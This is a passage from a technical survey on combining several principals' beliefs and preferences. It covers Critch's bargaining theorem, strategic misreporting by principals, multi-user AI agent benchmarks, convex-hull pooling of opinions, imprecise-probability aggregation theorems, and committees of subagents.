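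The principals may also have private information. Critch's theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them, so only persistent disagreement remains. If Bob has secretly seen the cake, he has evidence as well as a different prior, and Ann would change her mind if she knew what he had seen. She might offer him a larger weight in return for the information. Critch considered having each principal say how their beliefs would respond to the other's, then looking for a pair of beliefs consistent with both responses. There may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear which to use.

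Even when nobody has private evidence, the principals may lie about their beliefs. Suppose Bob tells the robot that he gives red and green an equal chance, while Ann reports her beliefs honestly. If the cake is red, Ann's weight rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. This is just below the 2/3 she needs to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. If the cake is green, Bob's weight rises to about 0.83 and he gets all of it. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Ann expects 18, less than if they had simply agreed to share. Ann can lie in the same way:

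| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reports honestly** | Ann 27, Bob 27 | Ann 18, Bob 29 |
| **Ann reports 50–50** | Ann 29, Bob 18 | Ann 20, Bob 20 |

This choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of them does better by lying, whatever the other does, but if both lie, the robot keeps equal weights and splits the cake, and they lose the whole benefit of the bet. So although honest principals would choose the policy Critch described, they can't safely get it by just typing their beliefs into a machine that applies the formula.

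Critch noted that principals might also exaggerate their fallbacks to get a larger weight. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds the same problem when AI is trained on feedback from groups with conflicting values. People may report their preferences strategically to influence the final model, so designers need rules that don't reward strategic reporting.

Finally, the principals need a way to make the agreement last. Critch and Russell note that bet-settling contracts help only if people remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and that principals usually still exist in the world where their machine acts. Forethought suggests that two major powers could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce their deal, or gradually merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency. It thinks these arrangements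 are possible but is unsure whether they would work. They would weaken Dai's original case for merging, which relied on the AIs needing to check the successor only once.

### AI agents with several principals

Some AI systems, such as shared office assistants, already act for more than one person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyzes the problem using the law of agency, which covers trustees with several trusts and lawyers with several clients. An agent with conflicting duties can sometimes ask all its principals for consent, but this would be highly impractical for an AI system with thousands or millions of them. The Pareto condition and Critch's bargaining both rely on unanimous agreement, which may be hard even to discover among so many principals.

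*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studies language models that recommend something for a group. It points out that the members' ratings determine a joint choice only once someone picks a rule for combining them. If nobody has specified a rule, the model may choose one itself.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, define the task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities within rules about authority and privacy. Someone outside the system fixes the weights. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on three tasks:

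- choosing which instructions to follow when, say, a chief executive and an engineer want opposite things
- guarding confidential data such as salaries
- scheduling a meeting for people with different calendars

Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent. The models often protected privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3, the best model at scheduling, succeeded in 80.1 percent of cases overall, with rates of 85.2 percent when participants disclosed their full availability and 75.0 percent when they disclosed only part of it.

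These results show that even applying a given rule for several principals is difficult, and that private information makes it harder. But the users in Yang and colleagues' tests have no priors of their own, and differ in what they want, what they know and how much authority they have. If two managers disagreed about whether a product would sell, they might both want to bet on it, and an assistant with fixed weights would leave that bet unmade, as the fixed-weight cake robot does. Critch's rule would give more influence to the manager whose forecasts proved better, whatever their rank, though a company may have good reasons to prefer its existing hierarchy.

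Weights can also change over time when the principals share the same beliefs. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI that maximises the total discounted payoff of principals who differ in patience. Suppose one principal multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.99 for each step of delay, and the other by 0.9. The patient one's relative weight then grows by 10 percent per step and is about 2.6 times as large after ten steps. Everyone can predict this shift from the start, whereas the shift in Critch's theorem depends on what the machine observes.

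More recent work does let beliefs differ, though in other arrangements. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a principal who offers an agent a contract with payments that depend on results, when the two have different models of how actions change the world. A principal who ignores this difference may offer a poor contract or one that the agent rejects. In the proposed method, the principal starts with a list of models the agent might have and uses Bayes' rule to learn which one the agent has. The paper assumes that the principal knows the truth, so the disagreement is an error to allow for when setting the payments, and nobody has to decide how much influence each side's beliefs deserve.

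*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) goes further and lets several AI agents hold different subjective beliefs, including beliefs about each other's private information and future behaviour. A central mechanism collects their confidential reports and can send each agent a private recommendation. The agents remain separate and act strategically, so the setup is closer to Dai's option of trading than to a merger, but it includes the private information and strategic reports that Critch's theorem leaves out.

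## Keeping the set of opinions instead of an average, 1974 to 2025

Critch's successor keeps every principal's beliefs but needs weights to choose between them. A group that only has to state its beliefs, such as a panel of forecasters, doesn't need weights and can keep all its members' distributions as its own opinion. Isaac Levi gave philosophical reasons for doing this, and later writers have compared it with averaging, axiom by axiom. Most of this work assumes that the members have the same tastes, or ignores tastes.

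### Consensus as common ground

Levi (1985), in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, distinguished the consensus people reach at the end of an inquiry from the consensus they already share at the start. Two scientists who want to test a disputed theory together can begin from the beliefs they both hold and suspend judgement on the rest, so that neither takes for granted what the other denies.

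How to suspend judgement about a probability is less obvious, since a probability of 0.3 is neither true nor false. Levi argued that people use probabilities to calculate expected values, so they suspend judgement between two distributions by ruling out neither for that purpose. If Ann and Bob do this, their joint opinion about rain includes both 0.3 and 0.9. They agree that the probability is at least 0.3 and at most 0.9.

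Settling on 0.6 would be a different kind of agreement, because nobody has found evidence for 0.6 and both of them rejected it until they needed a compromise. Levi argued that if a group's opinion must be a single distribution, the group can reach consensus only through "revolution, conversion, voting, bargaining or some other psychological or social process". Stewart and Ojea Quintana, who build on Levi's view, accept that a group may sometimes want such a compromise but deny that it is common ground.

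In 1974 Levi had applied similar reasoning to one person's change of mind. If Ann jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, she adopts a view she currently rules out. On Levi's account, she should first widen her opinion to include both numbers, and then let evidence narrow it. But Levi wrote that disagreement alone is not a good enough reason to open one's mind.

Levi's set also contains every weighted average of the members' distributions, so for Ann and Bob it is the convex hull [0.3, 0.9]. This fits awkwardly with the idea of common ground, because the set includes 0.6, which Ann and Bob agree in rejecting. Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise this difficulty and reply with Levi's argument that averages are potential resolutions of the conflict, which people who suspend judgement shouldn't exclude in advance.

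### Axioms that a set can satisfy together

Stewart and Ojea Quintana defined a pooling function that returns the convex hull of the members' distributions, restated the usual axioms for sets, and checked which ones it satisfies. For example, Rodrigo and Stefan both gave dry weather a probability of 0.5 but disagreed about heavy and light rain. Their hull gives heavy rain a range from 1/6 to 1/3. It gives dry weather exactly 0.5, whether or not they distinguish the two kinds of rain. The range for an event always runs from the lowest probability that any member gives it to the highest. It therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the function commutes with marginalisation. If all the members have the same distribution, the hull contains only that distribution.

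The hull is also externally Bayesian. Suppose again that the barometer falls, which doubles anyone's odds of rain. This changes a probability *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*):

| | Ann | Average | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the barometer falls | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After it falls | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

If Ann and Bob pool first, they start with [0.3, 0.9] and update every number in it, which gives about [0.46, 0.95]. If they update first, Ann gets about 0.46 and Bob about 0.95, which span the same interval.

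This is because updating a weighted average gives an average of the members' updated distributions with new weights, as Raiffa had found. The hull contains the averages for all possible weights, so the new weights still give a distribution in the set. Levi and the statisticians Girón and Ríos had proved by 1980 that the hull commutes with conditioning on an event, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana extended this to evidence like the barometer's.

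A single distribution can satisfy all these conditions only if it is a copy of one member's, whereas the hull satisfies them and includes everyone's. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, add that the hull commutes with other kinds of learning. One is a form of Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating on evidence that makes nothing certain, such as a glimpse of a coat's colour by candlelight. Another is imaging, which moves the probability of each state the evidence excludes to the most similar remaining state. Linear pools commute with imaging but not with conditioning, and geometric pools do the opposite.

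Some of these conditions are easier to satisfy with a set because reporting a set commits the panel to less. A panel that ignored its members and always reported every possible distribution would fail the unanimity condition, but it would still give the same answer whether opinions were combined before or after the barometer reading. Commuting with evidence alone is therefore not much of an achievement for a set.

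The hull violates an axiom about private evidence. If only Ann reads the barometer, the pair's range becomes [0.46, 0.9], whereas updating the whole set would give [0.46, 0.95]. Franz Dietrich and Christian List had used this axiom to support multiplicative pooling. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept the violation because what only Ann has seen is not yet common ground. But it also means that the hull handles the two climate experts with independent evidence no better than the linear and geometric pools do.

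### When everyone agrees that two things are unrelated

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler gave another argument for keeping the set of opinions. When people with the same evidence and equal skill disagree about some probabilities, they may still agree that one event is irrelevant to another. Elkin and Wheeler argue that if these people still agree on this after discovering their disagreement, their joint opinion should also treat the first event as irrelevant to the second.

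Averages rarely do. Suppose two people each consider *A* and *B* independent. The first gives both events a probability of 0.1, and the second gives both 0.9:

| | *A* | *B* | *A* and *B* | *A*, after learning *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

If the events were independent under the averaged opinion, their joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.41.

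Elkin and Wheeler present this as a dilemma. A group that adopts the average but still treats the events as unrelated can lose money to a gambler, as Bill and Sue did. If the group takes every price from the average, it must treat *B* as evidence about *A*, and it will pay for that evidence. Suppose the group wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether *A* happens. The averaged opinion gives it a 0.5 chance of guessing correctly without knowing whether *B* happens and a 0.82 chance with that knowledge, so the knowledge is worth 0.32. Each member expects to guess correctly with probability 0.9 with or without it, and so would pay nothing. In Elkin and Wheeler's example, two weather forecasters who average their opinions would pay to learn the result of a coin toss to help them predict rain in Riga.

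Whether such a payment is foolish depends on what *A* and *B* are. Elkin and Wheeler also describe two urns with the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One person is sure that most are red, the other is sure that most are white, and neither suspects that they disagree. Each thinks that a ball drawn from the first urn is no evidence about the second. Once they discover the disagreement, that ball becomes strong evidence about who is right, and therefore about the second urn. The average does well here, since after a red ball is drawn from the first urn, its probability that a ball from the second will be red rises from 0.5 to about 0.98.

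This is why the principle applies only if the members still consider the events unrelated after they learn that they disagree. The probabilities in the table could describe either a coin and the weather or two urns. A pooling function that uses only those probabilities can't treat the two cases differently, so the members have to say which kind of case they are in.

### The convex hull or only the members' distributions

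The convex hull includes the average that gives *A* and *B* a joint probability of 0.41. If the second person has weight *w*, the average's joint probability exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by 0.64 × *w*(1 − *w*). This difference is zero only when one person has all the weight, so the events are correlated in every distribution that the hull adds to the original two. The hull therefore does not preserve the agreed independence. The set of only the two original distributions preserves it, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that this set also satisfies the axioms that the hull satisfies.

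They defend the hull with a weaker condition of Levi's, that learning *B* must not change the group's range for *A*. The hull satisfies it because the range is [0.1, 0.9] before and after learning *B*, although the numbers inside the range change, with 0.5 becoming 0.82.

Whether the extra averages matter depends on how the group makes decisions. If it prefers one act to another only when every distribution agrees, they make no difference. They can matter under Levi's rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose news of *B* costs 0.2. Under the equal average, buying it and guessing accordingly is worth 0.82 − 0.2 = 0.62, while guessing either way without it is worth 0.5. The hull thus lets the group buy news that both members consider worthless, as it let Seidenfeld's two medical experts pay to learn the weather in China. If the set contains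 only the two members' distributions, the rule excludes this plan.

In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992), Kyburg and Pittarelli argued that averages can also contradict what people know. For example, everyone might know that a manufacturer has biased a die so that one of the numbers 1 and 2 has a probability of 3/12 and the other 1/12. The equal average of the two possibilities is a fair die, even though everyone knows the die is biased.

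Their second example is a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. Someone prices bets on two tosses by averaging the probabilities from the two extreme cases, which gives 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads then tails. An opponent sells this person a ticket for 13 that pays 100 on two heads, and buys one from them for 25.50 that pays 150 on heads then tails. Both prices are fair under the averaged probabilities. But if the true probability of heads is *p*, the opponent expects to gain 150*p* − 250*p*² − 12.5, which is positive for every *p* strictly between 0.1 and 0.5 and peaks at 10 when *p* is 0.3.

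A Bayesian who was sure that the coin's bias was either 0.1 or 0.5 would hold the averaged opinion, and the opponent gains nothing at those two values, so the example does not prove that the opinion is incoherent. It does show that averaging can introduce a definite opinion that nobody meant to adopt, in this case that no bias between 0.1 and 0.5 is possible.

If the averages are dropped, Ann and Bob's joint opinion allows 0.3 and 0.9 but excludes everything in between, including a compromise they might later want. Elkin and Wheeler would let groups use convex sets without requiring them to. They also warn against recording only the range for each event. In their example, both forecasters in one pair think a coin toss is irrelevant to rain, while both in another pair think it is relevant but disagree about whether heads makes rain more or less likely. The two pairs have the same ranges for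 heads, for rain, and for rain given heads, so a group has to keep the distributions themselves to record what its members agree on.

### Extreme members, lost numbers and decisions

Both kinds of set include every member's opinion, however strange. Elkin and Pettigrew borrow the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of Harry, a colleague who insists that 2 + 2 is not 4. If Harry joins the group, its set of opinions about 2 + 2 must include his. An expert who knows how the panel pools opinions could also deliberately report an extreme probability to widen the panel's range to something like [0.01, 0.99].

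Stewart and Ojea Quintana would reply that nobody has to seek common ground with Harry. That is reasonable for people who can choose their partners, but a committee with fixed membership may not have that choice. Evidence can also narrow the range. Ten independent signs of rain, each doubling the odds, would change [0.01, 0.99] to a range from about 0.91 to almost 1. But if a member gives rain a probability of zero, the bottom of the range stays at zero whatever the evidence.

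The set also leaves out how many people hold each view. Nine forecasters at 0.3 and one at 0.9 produce the same range as Ann and Bob, although the ten forecasts average 0.36. The decision theorist Robert Nau objected that a union of opinions never shrinks as more people join, even though one would expect a larger panel to be more precise. A union also gives no extra weight to better-informed members. Using the intersection instead doesn't solve the problem, because it never grows as people join and may be empty.

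Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that this confuses two tasks. Someone who treats forecasters as evidence should account for their number and reliability, and Bayes' rule can do that. People looking for common ground should expect to find less of it as more people join. On this view, a group should reduce its uncertainty by investigating, because averaging adds no information.

Investigation can at first increase uncertainty, an effect known as dilation. Suppose Ann and Bob are both sure that a coin is fair and has nothing to do with the weather. After a day away, they hear from a friend only that the coin landed heads if it rained and tails if it didn't. Heads now has the same probability as rain, so their range for heads grows from 0.5 to [0.3, 0.9]. If the friend had instead said that it landed tails if it rained and heads if it didn't, the range would have grown to [0.1, 0.7]. Stewart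 and Ojea Quintana accept this and claim only that evidence can narrow a set, and that enough evidence generally does.

The same approach extends to members whose own beliefs are imprecise. If Ann's range is [0.2, 0.5] and Bob's is [0.4, 0.9], the hull is [0.2, 0.9]. *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities* (Ojea Quintana, 2024) shows that pooling sets in this way can still satisfy important axioms. The paper also covers people who disagree about which possibilities there are, as scientists may during a scientific revolution. They can find common ground by suspending judgement about the possibilities as well as the probabilities.

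Christian Genest and James Zidek raised a more practical doubt in their 1986 survey, where they said it was unclear how anyone could use such a set "at the end of the day". Several decision rules now exist, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it is worth between 1 and 7, depending on the probability of rain. A rule called maximality excludes an option only if another one is better under every distribution in the set, so it permits both. Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, also called Γ-maximin, selects the option with the highest worst-case value, which is the umbrella, because 6 is more than 1. It would still select the umbrella if carrying it were worth only 1.5, because leaving it is worth only 1 under Bob's probability. So the group can use the set to make decisions, but it has to add either a default option or an attitude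 to uncertainty, and that addition may decide whose opinion counts.

### Elkin and Pettigrew's assessment

Elkin and Pettigrew's 2025 survey compares both kinds of set with the linear, geometric and other multiplicative pools on eight axioms. The convex hull fails only the axiom about independence, and the set of the members' own distributions satisfies all eight.

No Regrets, one of the eight axioms, favours sets almost by design. It requires that a group never trade at a price that makes any member expect a loss. A single price can't satisfy this if the members disagree, but a group with a set can buy at the lowest member's valuation and sell at the highest. In the example used to support the axiom, Lisa and Stan are buying a used car together. Lisa would pay at most 6,000 dollars and Stan would pay 9,999, so they compromise on 8,000, and an appraiser then tells them that the car is worth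 at most 6,000. The example would be less persuasive if the car had turned out to be worth 10,000, because Lisa's caution would then have made them miss a bargain, which the axiom doesn't take into account.

Elkin and Pettigrew consider both sets too inclusive in cases like Harry's, even though both score highly. They mention proposals for giving members different weights but think the best solution is far from certain. They also worry that excluding people could end with one member deciding everything.

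They also ask whether accuracy could settle the choice. Their accuracy argument for linear pools also supports excluding distributions outside the hull from the set, but it doesn't show that every distribution inside belongs there. There is also no satisfactory way yet to score the accuracy of a whole set. Under any measure of the usual kind, some people with imprecise beliefs would have to expect a different opinion to be more accurate than their own. The philosopher Jason Konek has proposed a way around this, but the technical details are unfinished.

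## Groups that keep a set of priors, 2016 to 2026

A panel that only reports beliefs can keep all its members' distributions, but a group that acts for people with different tastes also needs utilities. It could combine one utility function, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with a credal set instead of a single prior. It would then have Bewley preferences, ranking one act above another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. The impossibility theorems assume that the group has a single prior, so using a set might seem to avoid their conclusions.

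### Only priors that everyone allows

Danan and colleagues tested this idea with a model in which the members can have imprecise beliefs too. In their example, the European Commission must evaluate a climate policy for the French and British governments. The French think the probability of 4°C of warming under this policy is between 10 and 50 percent, and the British think it is between 40 and 60 percent.

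The full Pareto condition in this model requires the group to find *f* at least as good as *g* whenever every member does, where each member checks all the distributions in their own set. Danan and colleagues also assume diverse tastes, which is Mongin's condition of independent utilities: each member cares about something that leaves all the others indifferent. Their first theorem is that the group satisfies full Pareto exactly when

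- its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions (plus a constant), with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and
- its credal set lies inside the credal set of every member with a positive weight.

If both governments count, the Commission can use only probabilities from 40 to 50 percent, so its beliefs are more precise than either government's.

To see why, suppose the Commission also allowed 55 percent and was offered a side deal in something that only the French care about. The deal gives the French 52 units of utility for certain and takes away 100 if warming reaches 4°C. Their expected gain is 52 − 100*p*, which is at least 2 for every probability they allow. The British are indifferent, so the Commission must accept the deal. But at 55 percent the French would lose 3 on average, and the Commission's expected utility would fall by 3 times the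 French weight. The Commission must therefore either drop the 55 percent or give the French no weight. Kensei Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* proves the general case this way. The payoffs of the deal come from a plane that separates the distribution outside the member's set from the set itself, much as in Samet's proof about bets.

If a member with a sharp prior has any weight, the group must adopt exactly that prior. Ann's 0.3 and Bob's 0.9 therefore can't both have weight if their tastes are diverse, and a group whose members all have different sharp priors must adopt one member's prior. Danan and colleagues point out that the members' sharpness and the Pareto condition are enough to get this result, without assuming that the group is sharp.

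The theorem is more encouraging for people who are unsure. Their sets may well overlap if they have different but consistent evidence, or if they all start from the same standard model but don't fully trust it. Billot and colleagues also needed an overlap to explain why people with credal sets don't bet with each other.

### Dick and Jane with an imprecise prior

Dick gives the event *E* a probability of 0.1 and silver a utility of 0.1, while Jane's numbers are 0.3 and 0.4. Both prefer *f* to *g* by 0.005. Suppose their group uses the average utility for silver, 0.25, and keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3:

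| Probability of *E* | Value of *f* | Value of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.098 |

This group prefers *g* to *f* at every probability in its set, so it doesn't leave the two acts unranked. With a utility of 0.25 for silver, the difference in their expected utilities doesn't depend on the probability of *E*. The group would therefore still prefer *g* if its set included every probability from 0 to 1.

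Yet the two probability–utility pairs of 1989 represent everything Dick and Jane agree on, because they keep each person's probability with that person's utility. A group with Bewley preferences has to use one utility function with every prior. The proof by Danan and colleagues uses lists of products of probability and utility, with one product for each state and outcome. Full Pareto requires each of the group's lists to be a weighted sum of the members' lists, apart from a constant for each state. The two original pairs meet this requirement, but no single utility function does if its value for silver lies between Dick's and Jane's.

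This step of the proof extends a result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015), which covers members and groups with sets of utility functions. So an imprecise group can respect both Dick and Jane, as long as it is imprecise about beliefs and tastes together.

### Degrees of plausibility

A credal set has a hard edge, since each distribution is either in it or out of it. Perhaps the governments could compromise more easily if plausibility came in degrees. In Nakamura's model, each agent attaches a penalty *c*(*p*) to every distribution *p*. The most plausible distributions have a penalty of zero, and there must be at least one of them. The agent finds *f* at least as good as *g* if, for every *p*,

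expected utility of *f* under *p* + *c*(*p*) ≥ expected utility of *g* under *p*.

An implausible distribution can block a preference for *f* only if *f* does much worse than the alternative under that distribution. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

The problem is harder when members rate distributions by degree of plausibility instead of simply ruling them in or out. Under full Pareto and diverse tastes, the group's penalty for a distribution must be at least as large as each member's penalty times that member's weight. Some distribution must have a group penalty of zero, so every member with a positive weight must also give that distribution a penalty of zero. Suppose the French find 30 percent the single most plausible figure, the British find 31 percent the most plausible, and both penalise other figures only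 slightly. No figure has a penalty of zero for both, so one government must lose all its weight. If they instead ruled in every figure from 10 to 50 percent and from 40 to 60 percent respectively, and ruled out the rest, both could have positive weight because the ranges overlap.

Such preferences can violate transitivity as well as completeness, so the group gives up more of ordinary rationality and gains nothing. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weakening of the Pareto condition would help.

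### When Pareto applies only to shared tastes

For ordinary credal sets, weakening the Pareto condition does help. Danan and colleagues' second theorem applies Pareto only to acts whose possible outcomes every member values alike, up to the scale of their utilities. It assumes only that there are two outcomes everyone ranks the same way, so tastes needn't be diverse. The group's utility function must again be a weighted sum, but the group's credal set can lie anywhere inside the members' convex hull, as with the shared umbrella.

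For the Commission, this means any probabilities from 10 to 60 percent. The limits would be the same if the French range were only 10 to 30 percent, but under the first theorem the Commission would then have to ignore one government. The restricted condition achieves this by excluding agreements like the one on *f*, because Dick and Jane value silver differently.

The hull is only an upper limit on the group's set of priors. Ann and Bob could even adopt Ann's 0.3 as a sharp prior and still give weight to Bob's tastes. With a larger set, fewer policies are clearly worse than another, so the policymaker has more to choose from. Danan and colleagues mention this flexibility as an advantage.

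Choosing among them requires a further rule. Danan and colleagues show that if the rule is transitive, mildly continuous and consistent with the rankings the group already has, it must value each act at

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α measures caution and can vary from act to act. For Ann and Bob, leaving the umbrella at home is worth between 1 and 7. With α = ½ it is worth 4, exactly as if rain had a probability of 0.6. When there are only two states, a constant α of ½ matches the sharp prior 0.6 for every act, so nobody could tell from the pair's choices that they had kept a set.

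With more caution, no sharp prior fits all of the group's valuations. At α = ¾, leaving the umbrella is worth 2.5, as if the probability of rain were 0.75. A ticket that pays 10 if it rains is worth between 3 and 9, so at the same α its value is 4.5, as if the probability were 0.45. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) suggests a similar two-step procedure for groups whose members are unsure of their tastes. The group first uses a coherent ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared, then settles those cases with a less coherent rule that always gives an answer.

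### Respecting people who withhold judgement

A small credal set can also leave out the members' doubts. If Ann and Bob both had the range [0.2, 0.8], the second theorem would let their group adopt 0.8 as a sharp prior, and the group would then be sure of things that neither member is.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) studied a dual of the Pareto condition, which says that if no member finds *f* at least as good as *g*, the group must not either. A member may not find *f* at least as good because they prefer *g* or because they cannot rank the two, so the condition also covers members who abstain.

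Without restrictions, the dual condition is even more demanding than Pareto. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, Ann and Bob are politicians who must choose between the status quo, worth 0 to both, and a reform. In state A the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in state B it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. They have the same credal set, with probabilities for state A from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Probability of state A | Ann expects | Bob expects | Average |
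|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Ann can't judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for her at probability 0.8. Bob can't either, because the reform is better for him at 0.2. Under the dual condition, the group therefore can't make that judgment. But if the group averages their utilities, the reform yields −20 in both states, so the group must prefer the status quo whatever its credal set is.

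This is spurious unanimity between people with identical beliefs, who agree only because each has a different part of the set in mind. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if tastes are diverse, the dual condition implies that either everyone with a positive weight has the same sharp prior or only one member's tastes count. Sharing a credal set, which was enough for full Pareto, is therefore not enough for the dual condition.

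The single utility function is again part of the problem. If the group kept combinations of the members' opinions, one combination would have Ann using 0.8 and Bob using 0.2. Ann, Bob and the group would then all expect 10 from the reform, so the group could withhold judgement as they do. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, found that the dual condition causes no such impossibility when everyone agrees on the probabilities and both the members and the group have sets of utility functions. The condition requires only that, for each way of picking one utility function from every member's set, the group's set includes a weighted sum of those functions.

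### Which priors the group may not discard

Kurata and Nakamura also restricted the dual condition to acts whose outcomes the members value alike. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth adopting only if state A has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann's range is now 0.6 to 0.8, so she is unsure about the reform, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, so he is against it. A group with the sharp prior 0.8 would satisfy Danan and colleagues' second theorem and adopt the reform, although neither politician endorses it.

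The restricted dual condition excludes this. It holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and, for every way of picking one distribution from each member's credal set, the group's credal set contains some weighted average of those picked. For the two politicians, the most restrictive choice is 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, so the group's set must include at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6. A sharp prior of 0.45 would meet this requirement.

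The group must keep every distribution that all its members allow, because picking the same distribution from each member's set and averaging the picks, with any weights, gives that distribution back. The Commission therefore can't discard anything between 40 and 50 percent. If it also satisfies the restricted Pareto condition, it can't add anything outside 10 to 60 percent.

So this condition can force a group to be imprecise, but only if its members already are. In a group of Bayesian agents, each member has only one distribution, and any weighted average of those distributions satisfies the condition. Oddly, two politicians whose ranges are far apart may settle on a sharp prior, while two who share the range [0.2, 0.8] must keep all of it.

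Kurata and Nakamura derived the same limits on the group's credal set from a condition that applies even where tastes differ. The condition requires the group to respect agreements that survive when each member also evaluates the acts with everyone else's beliefs. This addresses the possible worry that the restricted conditions neglect harmless agreement between people with slightly different tastes.

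### Caution as an axiom

Requiring a group of Bayesian agents to respect its members' agreements does not force the group to be imprecise. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, studied members with sharp priors whose group judges each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. The group's beliefs are imprecise, but its preferences are complete because it ranks every pair of acts. The paper uses two Pareto conditions, one for acts whose probabilities the members agree on and one for bets on different events with the same prizes. These conditions again limit the group's priors to weighted averages of the members' priors, but a group with a single sharp prior can still satisfy both.

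Alon and Gayer get the whole hull by adding a third axiom, which Li (2022) restates in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*. Under this axiom, if even one member thinks an event with an agreed probability is more likely than another event, the group must prefer to bet on the event with the agreed probability. Suppose Ann and Bob can bet on rain or on a wheel with an agreed 40 percent chance of winning. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.3, so the group must choose the wheel, whatever Bob thinks. The same holds for any wheel with a chance above 30 percent, so the group's lowest probability for rain can't be above 0.3. Bob gives dry weather 0.1, so by the same argument the group's highest probability for rain must be at least 0.9. The group must therefore keep every probability in [0.3, 0.9].

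Li replaced the three axioms with one. The group must prefer *f* to *g* if, by every member's tastes, *f* under every reasonable distribution is better than *g* under one particular reasonable distribution. The wheel beats the bet on rain by this standard too, since it is worth 0.4 under every distribution and the bet is worth only 0.3 under Ann's. Under this axiom, a group that uses the worst-case rule must keep the whole set of reasonable distributions. Li also proves that the axiom itself implies an aversion to uncertain probabilities.

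With these additions, the possible credal sets for two small groups are as follows. In the first group, Ann and Bob have sharp priors for rain and diverse tastes. In the second, both assign rain the probability range [0.2, 0.8].

| Condition on the group | Ann 0.3, Bob 0.9 | Both [0.2, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto | 0.3 or 0.9 alone, and the other person has no weight | any interval or point within [0.2, 0.8] |
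| Pareto for shared tastes | any interval or point within [0.3, 0.9] | any interval or point within [0.2, 0.8] |
| Pareto and its dual, both for shared tastes | any interval or point within [0.3, 0.9] | exactly [0.2, 0.8] |
| Li's axiom, with the worst-case rule | exactly [0.3, 0.9] | exactly [0.2, 0.8] |

Danan and colleagues recall that when members and group are averse to uncertain probabilities, full Pareto fails even if everyone has the same beliefs. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and the group all use the worst-case rule, and all give state A a probability range of [0.2, 0.8]. A gamble gives Ann 1 in state A and Bob 1 in state B, and nothing otherwise. Ann and Bob each value it at 0.2 and would rather have a sure 0.3. But the group averages their utilities, which gives 0.5 in both states, so it prefers the gamble.

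In *Robust Social Planning*, a different kind of caution leads back to a single prior. The planner worries that all the members' models may be wrong, so the worst case also covers distributions near the chosen set, with a penalty for their distance from it. The planner may use any part of the convex hull but always chooses one member's sharp prior, because this maximises welfare as the planner measures it. Removing distributions can raise the worst case but never lower it. For the umbrella left at home, the ordinary worst case is 1 if the planner keeps all of [0.3, 0.9] and 7 if the planner keeps only Ann's 0.3. This is a doubtful reason to believe Ann, since the planner chooses her prior because it makes the prospects look better, not because it has better evidence behind it.

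## Committees of subagents with vetoes, 2019 to 2026

Even if a group is allowed to keep gaps in its preferences, its members may prefer to close them. AI researchers have debated this since 2019, using the model of a committee that changes what it has only if every member agrees. The members are often subagents, which are parts of a larger system that can each be described as having beliefs and preferences.

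### A committee that nobody can exploit

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) pointed out that a common argument for utility maximisation rules out cycles in an agent's preferences but not gaps. The argument is that a capable agent must act as if it maximises a utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. An agent with a gap in its preferences, however, might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one and also refuse the reverse swap, so it keeps what it has.

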